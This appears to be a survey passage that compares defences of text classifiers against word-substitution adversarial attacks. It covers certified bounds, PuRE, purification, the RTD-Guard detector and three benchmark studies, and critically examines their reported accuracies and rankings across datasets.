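With bounds of 0.5 and 0.1, and shifts of 0.2 and 0.4, output i can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14. Suppose a classifier's two label scores are 1.0 apart and neither can move by more than 0.14. The gap then stays at 0.72 or more, so the predicted label cannot change.

The study works out such matrices for convolutional networks, LSTM recurrent networks and S4, a state-space model. On IMDB, the method raised the LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 0.2% to 76.8%, compared with 74.2% for ASCC in the same test. Clean accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. One pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation.

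The claim of certified robustness is weaker. For recurrent networks, the matrix covers only the last step in each reading direction. A word swapped earlier in the review affects the output through the network's memory, and the bound on the last step does not limit how much that memory can change. The study also reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. Both numbers match the recurrent networks' results under PSO, an ordinary search attack, so they measure robustness to only one attack. Under PWWS, the same network was 7.5 points less accurate.

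The comparison on BERT has larger problems. It lists 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for the growth-bound method, ahead of eleven other defences, with FreeLB++ at 45.3%. The figures for undefended BERT and nine of the eleven defences match those in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, apart from rounding, so the study probably copied them. It tested its own method on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, without the benchmark's cap on changed words.

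The base model also differs. The study kept BERT's weights frozen and trained a small network on top, whereas Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. The study's table has no result for the frozen model without the growth bounds, so we cannot tell how much the bounds contributed. The bounds apply only to the added network. Swapping a word changes the vectors that BERT passes to this network at every position, and nothing in the method limits that change.

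There are two more reasons for caution. The table gives SAFER 9.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.5% in Li and colleagues' benchmark. TextFooler, which usually changes the classifier's prediction on most reviews, would have succeeded on under 2% of the texts that the growth-bound classifier got right. Text-CRS, a 2024 smoothing method, is the only defence with matching attack settings, and it scores 84.4%. If both figures come from 500 reviews, the growth-bound classifier's 6.2-point lead exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points, but the result needs an independent test on a fully fine-tuned BERT.

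### Removing the dominant direction

PuRE, the method that Wang, Xiao and colleagues propose, changes the vectors that BERT produces. In the last layer, the vectors of a text's word pieces tend to share one dominant direction, to which common words such as "the" contribute heavily. PuRE removes it by computing

X − (Xv)vᵀ

where X is the table of vectors, one row per word piece, and v is the dominant direction, a vector of length 1. Take three word pieces with the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0). Their dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The large part that the three had in common has gone, and the differences between them remain.

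PuRE then mixes the vectors using attention with no trainable weights, and averages them into a single vector representing the text. Wang, Xiao and colleagues reason that attacks exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots near the decision boundary.

On SST-2, PuRE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler, from 30.4% to 47.2% under TextBugger and from 13.8% to 36.0% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Adding up to four adversarial versions of each training text gave less robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around three or four.

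Their tests of the separate parts only partly support the explanation. Under TextFooler, removing the direction alone gave 10.3%, and the attention step alone gave 16.1%. Most of the gain requires both steps. After both, the vectors within a sentence are also much more similar to one another than in ordinary BERT, so each may reflect the whole sentence more and its own word less. That could protect against single swaps whether or not attacks exploit the dominant direction.

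Randomness accounts for another part of PuRE's gain. To save time, PuRE estimates the dominant direction with a randomised method, which adds noise to the classifier's output. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 24.5%, so about a quarter of the gain disappeared. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, accuracy was 3.9% with the exact calculation, 17.2% with the randomised one and 2.3% without any defence, so nearly all of the gain depends on the randomness. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that unpredictable outputs make it harder to construct an attack. If so, many adversarial examples may still exist that the search fails to find.

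PuRE works less well with Qwen2.5, a generative language model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five barely raised it further and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 87.6%.

PuRE requires fine-tuning the model with the module in place, so a defender cannot simply add it to a finished classifier. The fine-tuning is ordinary and uses no adversarial texts. AdvFooler, a 2024 method in the same tests, randomises the classifier's internal vectors as it processes a text. It raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 to only 11.6%.

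### Masking and refilling words

Purification is meant to undo an attack before classification. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a four-step method that uses BERT's pre-trained ability to predict hidden words.

1. Make ten copies of the text. In each, hide some words at random and insert extra masks between words.
2. Let BERT fill every mask with a word that suits the context.
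3. Classify each of the ten refilled texts.
4. Average the probabilities and choose the label with the highest average.

One IMDB review in their study contains the statement that oil "can not last forever". Against undefended BERT, TextFooler lowered the probability of "positive" from 93.2% to 38.3% with only a few word swaps. Against the classifier with purification, it changed much of the text, including "forever" to "endless", but the probability was still 80.1%. "Forever" returned in one refilled copy, while others had "endless" or "for endless years". Purification leaves many of the attacker's words in place, but the average over the copies can still give the right label.

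On 1,000 IMDB reviews, purification raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 2.8% to 51.0% when the attack could try 50 replacements per word, and from 20.4% to 81.5% when it could try only 12. Purification lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.0%. The gain on AG News was smaller, from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50 replacements. The RoBERTa results on AG News are hard to use because the row for the undefended model is identical to the IMDB row.

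These main results combine purification with extra training. Li, Song and Qiu used one model to refill masks and classify, and trained it for both tasks with shifts of the word embeddings. They tested the separate parts on 100 IMDB reviews, with 12 replacements per word. With an ordinary BERT refilling the masks, a classifier that had not been retrained reached 72% under TextFooler, compared with 10% without purification. Training one model for both tasks gave 76%, and adding embedding shifts gave 86%. A sample of 100 is too small to separate 72% from 76%, but most of the gain clearly doesn't require retraining the classifier.

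The fully trained version reached 63% with one refilled copy and 86% with ten, and using more than ten brought no further improvement. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that averaging over more copies makes the output smoother, which helps the attack detect small differences between synonyms. If so, part of the protection comes from noise in the output, as with PuRE.

The method works without the attacker's synonym list, but it relies on context to recover the right word. In a review, "great" and "terrible" may fit the context equally well, so refilling a masked adjective can erase or reverse the opinion. Li, Song and Qiu suggest that a large language model could refill masked words better. Such a model could also change more of the text, so a test would have to check that clean reviews keep their labels.

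### Detecting replaced words

A detector checks whether an incoming text looks like an attack, without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* uses a discriminator, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has substituted for the originals. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces because their replacements often do not quite fit the context.

The discriminator first gives every word piece a probability of being a replacement. The software then masks the most suspicious pieces and queries the classifier twice, with the original input and with the masked version. The detection score is

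S = (p − p_m)²

where p is the probability of the label predicted for the input, and p_m is the probability of the same label after masking. If S is above a threshold, the detector reports an attack.

Suppose the classifier labels the altered item about the spammer who "gets nine years in jailhouse" as Business with a probability of 85%. Masking "jailhouse" reduces this to 20%, so S is (0.85 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.42. In the original item, masking "slammer" might lower the probability of Science and Technology from 99% to 95%, so S would be only (0.99 − 0.95)² = 0.0016.

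Like friendly augmentation, the approach relies on the fact that undoing a single swap in a successful attack often restores the correct label. Looking for unnatural words also avoids a weakness of detectors that look for important ones. An attacker ranks words by their effect on the correct label, but a detector has access only to the wrong label produced by the attack, and different words may be important for that label.

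RTD-Guard needs neither adversarial texts for training nor access to the classifier's weights. Among the older detectors discussed in the RTD-Guard paper, DISP trains on adversarial texts, GradMask needs the classifier's gradients, and WDR queries the classifier once for each word. FGWS needs none of these because it replaces rare words with common synonyms, but it does worse against attacks that use common words. The defender still has to choose RTD-Guard's threshold on validation texts. The discriminator may also detect little when an attacker inserts natural-sounding words or rewrites whole sentences.

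A detector's results cannot be ranked alongside accuracy under attack, because a detector does not supply the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack flips 80% of these, or 736, leaving 184 correct. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the flipped texts, or 662. If blocking an attack counts as a success, the system handles 846 texts properly, or 84.6%. If the system must label every text, its accuracy is still 18.4%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether someone can review the blocked texts.

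False alarms make the comparison harder still. If 10 in every 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial, a detector that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts would raise about 500 false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary texts, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The attacks usually differ too. To measure accuracy under attack, researchers run a new search against the complete defended system, but they commonly test detectors on texts that already fool the undefended classifier. An attacker who can see which texts are blocked could keep searching for one that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

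### Knowledge of the attack and cost at inference

The table lists what each defence assumes about the attack and how much computation the defence needs per text. The numbers of copies for DNE, SAFER and RanMASK are the ones Li and colleagues used.

| Defence | What the defender must know | Work per text |
|---|---|---|
| DNE | likely replacements for each word | 100 classifier runs on AG News, 16 on IMDB |
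| ASCC | likely replacements for each word | 1 run |
| SAFER | likely replacements for each word | 100 runs on AG News, 16 on IMDB |
| RanMASK | that the attack changes few words | 100 runs on AG News, 16 on IMDB |
| Flooding, label smoothing | nothing | 1 run |
| Growth bounds | nothing | 1 run |
| PuRE | nothing | 1 run and a matrix calculation |
| Purification | that the attack changes single words | 10 refilling runs and 10 classifier runs |
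| RTD-Guard | that replacements look out of place | 2 classifier runs and 1 discriminator run |

Running 100 copies may be practical for an occasional text, but it makes thorough testing very slow. TextFooler sent SAFER an average of 350 queries per AG News item. At 100 copies per query, that is 35,000 runs of BERT for one item and 35 million for the usual sample of 1,000. Researchers therefore have a reason to use fewer copies when testing these methods, or to test them on fewer texts than defences that need only one run.

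Wang, Xiao and colleagues timed several defences on MRPC. At inference, PuRE took 1.1 times as long as ordinary BERT, AdvFooler 1.5 times and DNE 3 times. They report no increase for SAFER, which is hard to reconcile with its averaging over many copies of each input. The robustness gains listed for SAFER and DNE in this comparison are reversed relative to the study's main results, so the times may be swapped as well.

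If SAFER ran only once per text, the study left out the averaging that is supposed to make it robust. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 7.6% on SST-2 and 3.1% on MRPC, within about a point of undefended BERT on both. Without averaging, one would expect results this close to the baseline, so they are poor evidence that SAFER itself does not work on short texts.

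## What the side-by-side comparisons found

Most of the results come from researchers testing their own method against a few others. Three larger studies each trained models with a range of defences under one protocol and then attacked every model. FreeLB++ did best in the 2021 study, training on altered texts did best in the 2022 study, and changing the training temperature did best in the 2025 study.

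### Eleven defences on AG News and IMDB

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences, all built on BERT, by attacking 1,000 texts from each dataset under the same limits. They followed each method's original paper and tuned the settings on a development set. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack for one or two defences from each family.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
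|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

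FreeLB++ leads in five of the six columns. On AG News, it beats the next-best defence by 12.9 points under TextFooler and 10.9 under TextBugger, but under BERT-Attack it ranks seventh of the eleven defences, behind ordinary FreeLB.

On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat SAFER by 5.8, 2.9 and 1.4 points under the three attacks. With 1,000 texts per defence, a gap of up to about 4 points could be chance, so only the 5.8-point lead, under TextFooler, is convincing. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that FreeLB++ beats every other defence on IMDB by a large margin. FreeLB++ does have a practical advantage over SAFER, because it runs BERT once per review and SAFER runs it 16 times. FreeLB++ also raised clean accuracy, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB.

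Adversarial data augmentation was the second-best defence under TextFooler on AG News but helped much less on IMDB, where it gained 1.6 points under BERT-Attack. MixADA did no better, reaching 37.5% on AG News and 19.0% on IMDB under TextFooler, although Si and colleagues had found that it far outperformed one-off augmentation on IMDB.

The benchmark's rules also affected the ranking. For example, defenders and attackers used different synonym lists. About 70% of the words on the defenders' list also have an entry on the attackers' list, and for those words, 73% of the defenders' synonyms also appear on the attackers' list. When defenders could use the attackers' list on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 14.8 points to 46.6% for SAFER, by 16.2 points to 44.9% for DNE and by 10.8 points to 39.0% for ASCC. SAFER would then have ranked second, behind FreeLB++. In earlier papers, defenders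 and attackers shared the same list, which helps explain why these methods looked so strong there.

The way SAFER combines its random copies matters even more. With majority voting instead of averaged scores, its accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6%, 27 points above FreeLB++. The copies are so alike that the vote is nearly unanimous and often stays the same when one word changes. The attack then gets no information about which swaps bring the classifier closer to an error. Li and colleagues therefore ranked only the averaged version.

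### Altered texts and embedding shifts on film reviews

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared seven ways of training BERT, using IMDB and MR, a set of film-review sentences that closely resembles SST-2. Several of the same researchers later proposed SMAAT.

Three of the methods run an attack during training: A2T, a version of A2T that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, and BERT-Attack. SSMBA and back-translation add altered texts before training. PGD and LDS (local distribution smoothness) shift the embeddings, with different training losses:

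PGD: L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), y)

LDS: L(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x + δ))

PGD uses the correct label y to find the shift δ. LDS instead searches for the shift that moves the classifier's output furthest from its output for the unshifted text, whether or not that original output was correct.

To see how the two losses differ, Altinisik and colleagues fitted the simplest possible model, a line y = θx, with the same fixed shift for every point. If x and y both average zero over n points, their solutions reduce to

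θ(PGD) = Σxy / (Σx² + nδ²/2)

θ(LDS) = Σxy / (Σx² + nδ²)

With a true slope of 0.5, an average x² of 1 and a shift of 0.5, PGD gives a slope of 0.44 and LDS 0.40. Both lines are flatter than the ordinary fit, but PGD's is closer to it, which suggests that PGD should harm clean accuracy less.

The study tested each model with TextFooler, BAE, A2T's attack and PSO, a search that keeps many altered versions of a text and improves them together. The table gives percentages, and a lower attack success rate is better.

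| Training | Success of TextFooler, IMDB | Average of four attacks, IMDB | Average of four attacks, MR | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.6 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 85.3 |
| A2T | 86.5 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| A2T, BERT's predictions | 65.3 | 49.2 | 57.2 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 72.8 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| SSMBA | 81.3 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
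| Back-translation | 45.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 85.0 |
| LDS | 91.5 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 93.2 | 86.5 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 86.6 |

The paper defines the attack success rate as a share of all texts attacked. But the 94.7% rate against PGD on IMDB is higher than PGD's clean accuracy, so the rate probably covers only texts the model classified correctly before the attack. If so, accuracy under TextFooler was about 18% without a defence, 51% with back-translation and 5% with PGD.

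In their abstract, Altinisik and colleagues credit both augmentation before training and attacks during training with better robustness. In their conclusion, they rank attacks during training above ordinary augmentation. The results do not support that ranking, because back-translation, an augmentation method, has the best average on IMDB by 7.6 points and is level with the attack-based methods on MR. They suggest that long reviews make it easier for back-translation to produce good and varied texts.

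Their figures for A2T do not support their reasoning that training on an attack should protect best against it because the defence then matches the attack. Training with A2T lowered the success rate of A2T's own attack on IMDB only from 59.5% to 51.1%, while PGD lowered it to 43.0% and back-translation to 36.4%.

On clean texts, PGD did best on both datasets. It beat ordinary training by 0.3 points on IMDB and 1.3 on MR, but either difference could be due to chance. The attack-based methods lost 0.8 to 0.9 points on IMDB, more than sampling error would explain on 25,000 reviews.

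The differences were larger when models trained on MR were tested on Yelp business reviews. PGD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2%, while the three attack-based methods lowered it to between 80.4% and 83.6%. LDS, which also trains in embedding space, lowered it to 81.8%, so PGD's good clean results do not extend to embedding-space training in general.

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better clean accuracy to more specialised neurons. They trained models to recognise parts of speech, picked the five neurons most associated with each, and checked whether the words that most activated those neurons belonged to that part of speech. Across the eight parts of speech they list, 66% of the words matched after PGD and 46% after ordinary training. For past-tense verbs, though, all five words matched after ordinary training and none did after PGD.

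A second test used only the ten best neurons to predict part of speech. LDS scored 38.6%, PGD 35.3% and ordinary BERT 34.2%, but they rank in a different order on clean accuracy. None of this concerned sentiment, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

According to the paper's limitations section, all the experiments used BERT-small. A clean accuracy of 93.5% on IMDB is typical of the 12-layer BERT in other studies, so "BERT-small" may be a mistake.

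### A temperature method on short sentences

Wang and Lin excluded every defence that needs synonym lists or altered texts, because they wanted methods that work unchanged on many tasks. They compared seven existing defences and one of their own on six datasets, and attacked the full test sets using the library's default settings.

One of the existing methods, TTSO, divides the classifier's raw scores by a temperature of 10 before softmax during training. Wang and Lin's variant, TTSO++, sets the temperature separately for each text:

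T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. The table gives results for BERT on SST-2, in percent. The last column comes from a later study in which Wang, Xiao and colleagues proposed PuRE. It has the same first author and uses the same attack and test set.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | TextFooler, later study |
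|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 6.3 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 12.6 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 10.8 |
| TAVAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 | 12.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8 | 11.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | – |
| ALS | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 | 18.1 |
| TTSO | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | – |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | – |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT gained only 2 to 4 points under TextFooler and 4 to 6 under TextBugger. TTSO++ gained 37 points under TextFooler and 25 under TextBugger, with no loss of clean accuracy. Wang and Lin write that embedding-space methods often overfit to specific attack patterns. This is an odd explanation, because these methods never train on attack texts.

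Their explanation of why TTSO++ beats TTSO is also doubtful. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ still beat TTSO in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, covering four datasets and two attacks. The advantage may be real, but a temperature change of at most 3.5% is unlikely to explain it.

### Training time

Two of the studies measured training time, which the table gives as a multiple of the time for ordinary fine-tuning. The columns come from different models and hardware, so they can be compared only roughly.

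| Training | Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | Altinisik and colleagues, MR | Wang and Lin, SST-2 | Wang and Lin, MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 1.4 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Back-translation | 2.7 | 1.7 | – | – |
| A2T | 20.3 | 11.7 | – | – |
| PGD | 2.0 (3 steps) | 1.8 (3 steps) | 6.3 (5 steps) | 10.2 (5 steps) |
| FreeLB | – | – | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| TAVAT | – | – | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Label smoothing | – | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |
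| TTSO and TTSO++ | – | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training with A2T took almost 27 hours on IMDB, compared with 79 minutes for ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues describe augmentation as the fastest type of defence because it generates the extra texts only once, but back-translation, an augmentation method, took longer than PGD on IMDB.

Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa's training. On SST-2, PGD took 6.3 times as long as standard training, which is about what five steps and a final update should take. FreeLB took 2.6 times as long, which is harder to explain because each of its steps also runs the network forwards and backwards.

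FreeLB++, the version of embedding-space training that won in 2021, is not fast, despite the method's reputation for speed. It takes 10 steps on IMDB and 30 on AG News. At 30 steps, each batch needs about 30 times the usual number of passes through the network, which may make FreeLB++ as slow as A2T.

### Why the winners differ

None of the winning methods took part in either of the other two studies.

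| | Li and colleagues | Altinisik and colleagues | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification data | AG News, IMDB | IMDB, MR | SST-2, MR, MRPC, SciTail |
| Embedding shifts | FreeLB++: 30 or 10 steps, no norm limit | 3 steps, norm limit 0.003 | 5 steps of 0.03 |
| Training on altered texts | one-off augmentation, MixADA | five methods | none |
| Temperature method | no | no | yes |
| Best under attack | FreeLB++ | back-translation on IMDB, four methods nearly level on MR | TTSO++ |

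No study compared the winning defences with one another, so the three studies do not contradict each other about which defence is best. The results that do conflict are for methods tested in more than one study.

The sharpest conflict is over PGD on IMDB. Under TextFooler, PGD lowered the attack success rate from 88.8% to 72.3% in Li and colleagues' test, but raised it from 80.6% to 94.7% in Altinisik and colleagues' test. A stronger attack probably doesn't explain the difference, because the undefended model was harder to fool in Altinisik and colleagues' test. The training settings probably matter more. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbations to a norm of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit Li and colleagues tried, even though they cite the finding that FreeLB does better without a limit.

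The tight limit explains why PGD might not help, but not why it made the model easier to fool. Li and colleagues' main result for PGD on AG News suggests a tight limit, as does their result for FreeLB, but PGD helped on IMDB.

It is unclear how the limit of 0.003 was applied. The 2022 paper calls it a limit on the norm but also describes clipping the shift to within plus or minus that value. If the software clipped each number in the shift separately, the shift for a 208-word review could reach a norm of 0.003 × √(208 × 768), or about 1.2, which is more than the 0.9 that FreeLB++ can reach in 30 steps of 0.03. The study's low ranking of embedding-space training is therefore poor evidence against FreeLB++, and the rise in attack success remains unexplained.

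Too few steps probably don't explain the small gains on SST-2. On AG News, FreeLB reached 45.8% once Li and colleagues loosened its limit, nearly 27 points above undefended BERT, and it probably also used five steps of 0.03. FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored only 5.7 points higher. On SST-2, Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that FreeLB++ with 30 steps gained 8.9 points under TextBugger, not much more than the 6.2 points that Wang and Lin found for PGD and TAVAT. Including FreeLB++ in the 2025 study would probably not have changed which defence did best on SST-2.

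The dataset seems to explain more of the variation in gains than the number of steps does. Wang, Xiao and colleagues ran PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT on SUBJ, a set of sentences labelled subjective or objective, and found gains of 19 to 25 points under TextFooler. The same methods gained 4 to 6 points on SST-2 in that study.

Attack limits may widen the gap between the 2021 and 2025 results. Li and colleagues' cap for AG News would let an attack change 6 words of a 20-word sentence, while TextFooler's defaults set no limit. The number of candidate replacements per word can also matter. ASCC did far better on IMDB in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, which used 8 neighbours per word, than in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which used 50. The two studies also used different classifiers and attacks.

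Tuning was uneven too. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing but ran the embedding-space methods only at their library defaults. Retraining can also change the results by several points. Between the 2025 benchmark and the later study, PGD rose from 8.7% to 12.6% under TextFooler and Flooding-X fell from 11.6% to 4.1%. The order of PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT on SST-2 therefore means little, but variation of this size is far too small to explain TTSO++'s 28-point lead over the best defence that does not use temperature.

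The studies also differed in what they counted as a defence. Li and colleagues excluded voting from their ranking, but Wang and Lin had no comparable rule. The temperature method alters the probabilities that guide the attack's search, so its gain needs a separate check.

The disagreement over A2T and back-translation remains. Yoo and Qi found A2T training far more protective than back-translation against A2T's own attack on IMDB. Altinisik and colleagues took their A2T settings from that paper but found back-translation much more protective. A2T training also lowered clean accuracy in their study, whereas it raised it in the original one. Both studies used the same attack and dataset, so neither can explain the disagreement.

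It is also unknown whether the temperature method would beat FreeLB++ on AG News or IMDB, since the 2025 study did not use either dataset. None of the three studies tested QNLI.

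## How the choice of dataset and base model changes the ranking

Studies that use different datasets usually also differ in their attacks and training settings, so it is hard to tell how much the dataset matters. The benchmark by Li and colleagues gives a cleaner test because it applied the same eleven defences to the same base model on both AG News and IMDB. The rankings on the two datasets have almost nothing in common.

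### Ranking eleven defences twice

On each dataset, the defence with the highest accuracy under TextFooler gets rank 1, and tied defences share the average of their ranks. If d is the difference between a defence's two ranks and n is the number of defences, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

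| Defence | AG News | Rank | IMDB | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 1 | 45.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6% | 2 | 19.0% | 10.5 | 72.25 |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 3 | 22.0% | 7 | 16 |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 4 | 19.0% | 10.5 | 42.25 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 5.5 | 19.2% | 9 | 12.25 |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 5.5 | 39.5% | 2 | 12.25 |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 7 | 29.4% | 3 | 16 |
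| TAVAT | 31.0% | 8 | 28.2% | 4 | 16 |
| DNE | 28.7% | 9 | 28.0% | 5 | 16 |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 10 | 19.4% | 8 | 4 |
| PGD | 24.8% | 11 | 26.0% | 6 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 232, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 232)/(11 × 120) = −0.05. The same calculation gives 0.04 under TextBugger and 0.17 under BERT-Attack.

FreeLB++ ranks first on both AG News and IMDB, but augmentation falls from second on AG News to joint last with one other defence on IMDB, while SAFER rises from joint fifth to second. Someone who used the AG News results to choose a defence for long reviews would therefore do well with FreeLB++ but poorly with augmentation.

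Eleven defences are too few to estimate the correlation between rankings precisely. Two unrelated rankings of this length would give a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 in 95% of cases, so moderate agreement remains possible. Many ranks are also uncertain. Four defences on AG News lie between 31.0% and 31.8%, and five on IMDB between 19.0% and 22.0%. These differences are too small to rank the defences reliably with 1,000 texts.

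However, sampling error does not explain the largest changes. Augmentation beats FreeLB by 7.0 points on AG News and trails it by 10.4 on IMDB, and both gaps are well above the margin of about 4 points.

### Testing the explanations

AG News and IMDB differ in text length, number of labels and subject, and Li and colleagues used different settings for them. Recalculating the correlation with some defences left out, or with different settings, shows which of these differences could matter.

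| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All eleven defences | −0.05 |
| Without FreeLB++ | −0.41 |
| Without DNE, SAFER and RanMASK | −0.10 |
| Without augmentation and MixADA | 0.35 |
| PGD and FreeLB with looser norm limits on AG News | 0.24 |

**Text length.** Leaving out the two augmentation methods raises the correlation the most. Their poor results on IMDB may be due to text length, because a long review has far more possible variants than augmentation can cover. In the tests by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, one-off augmentation also gained much more on short SST-2 sentences than on IMDB. Both datasets have two labels, so the number of labels cannot explain that difference.

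Text length explains the results of the embedding-space methods less well. PGD gained 15.7 points on IMDB and 5.7 on AG News, while FreeLB gained 19.1 and 12.5. Based on length, one would expect smaller gains on IMDB, because the norm limit in these methods applies to the whole text and each word therefore moves less in a long review.

The low AG News results for PGD and FreeLB probably come from a norm limit that was too tight. In a separate experiment on AG News, Li and colleagues loosened the limit and reached 43.6% with PGD and 45.8% with FreeLB. These figures would move PGD from last place to third and FreeLB from seventh to second. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also reports a much higher result for FreeLB on AG News under TextFooler (49.9%), while its IMDB result (28.9%) is close to that of Li and colleagues. Some of the apparent effect of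 the dataset therefore comes from how well the methods were tuned.

The attack could change up to 30% of the words in each AG News text and up to 10% in each IMDB review. The same cap applies to every defence on a dataset, so it changes the ranking only if some defences take more word changes to break than others. Nobody has tested the eleven defences with the two caps swapped.

Rankings can also change between datasets when the rules for choosing synonyms stay the same. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* compares interval bound propagation with ATFL, which trains on texts altered by a fast gradient-based attack. With a convolutional network under the PWWS attack, interval bound propagation led ATFL by 12.3 points on IMDB but trailed it by 7.6 on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions and answers on ten topics.

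On Yahoo! Answers, interval bound propagation fell behind ATFL mostly because it had lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.1%, while ATFL had barely changed it. The figures imply that the attack succeeded on about 13% of correctly classified texts with interval bound propagation and 14% with ATFL.

**Number of labels.** AG News has four labels and IMDB has two, but the datasets also differ in text length and subject, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the number of labels. Restricting AG News to Sports and Business would halve the number of labels while keeping the length and style of the texts the same.

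**Ensemble size.** DNE, SAFER and RanMASK averaged predictions over 100 randomly altered copies of each text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. If predictions for single copies vary equally on both datasets, the average is √(100/16) = 2.5 times as noisy on IMDB, and noise can mislead the attack's search. The query counts fit this explanation. On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 1,493 queries against RanMASK and 605 against FreeLB, even though RanMASK classified fewer reviews correctly under attack.

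Noise may therefore have helped SAFER and DNE rise, but RanMASK fell four places with the same reduction in copies. Without these three methods, the correlation is still −0.10, so ensemble size cannot be the main cause of the disagreement.

The long texts probably explain why augmentation falls in the ranking, and tuning partly explains why PGD and FreeLB rise. The evidence does not separate the remaining causes.

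### Two versions of SST-2

Even results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable. The GLUE version of SST-2 has 67,349 training texts, and researchers test on its 872 validation sentences. The smaller release, which Wang and Lin used, has 6,920 labelled sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. The GLUE training set consists mostly of phrases cut from review sentences, which probably explains why Ivgi and Berant counted an average of only nine words per text.

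For undefended BERT, the choice of test set seems to matter little. Wang and Lin's figures imply that TextFooler succeeded on 92.8% of correctly classified sentences and TextBugger on 69.3%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports similar rates, 95.2% and 68.5%, for a published BERT classifier on a different test set, apparently the 872 validation sentences. Zhu, Gu and colleagues also tested on 872 sentences, but their figures imply a success rate of only 58.3% for TextBugger, 10 points lower than in the 2024 paper.

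The version could matter more for a defence. The larger file has almost ten times as many texts, so attacking all of them to augment the training data takes far more computation. A classifier trained on fragments may also learn different cues from one trained on whole sentences. None of the comparisons discussed so far includes the same defence trained on both versions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

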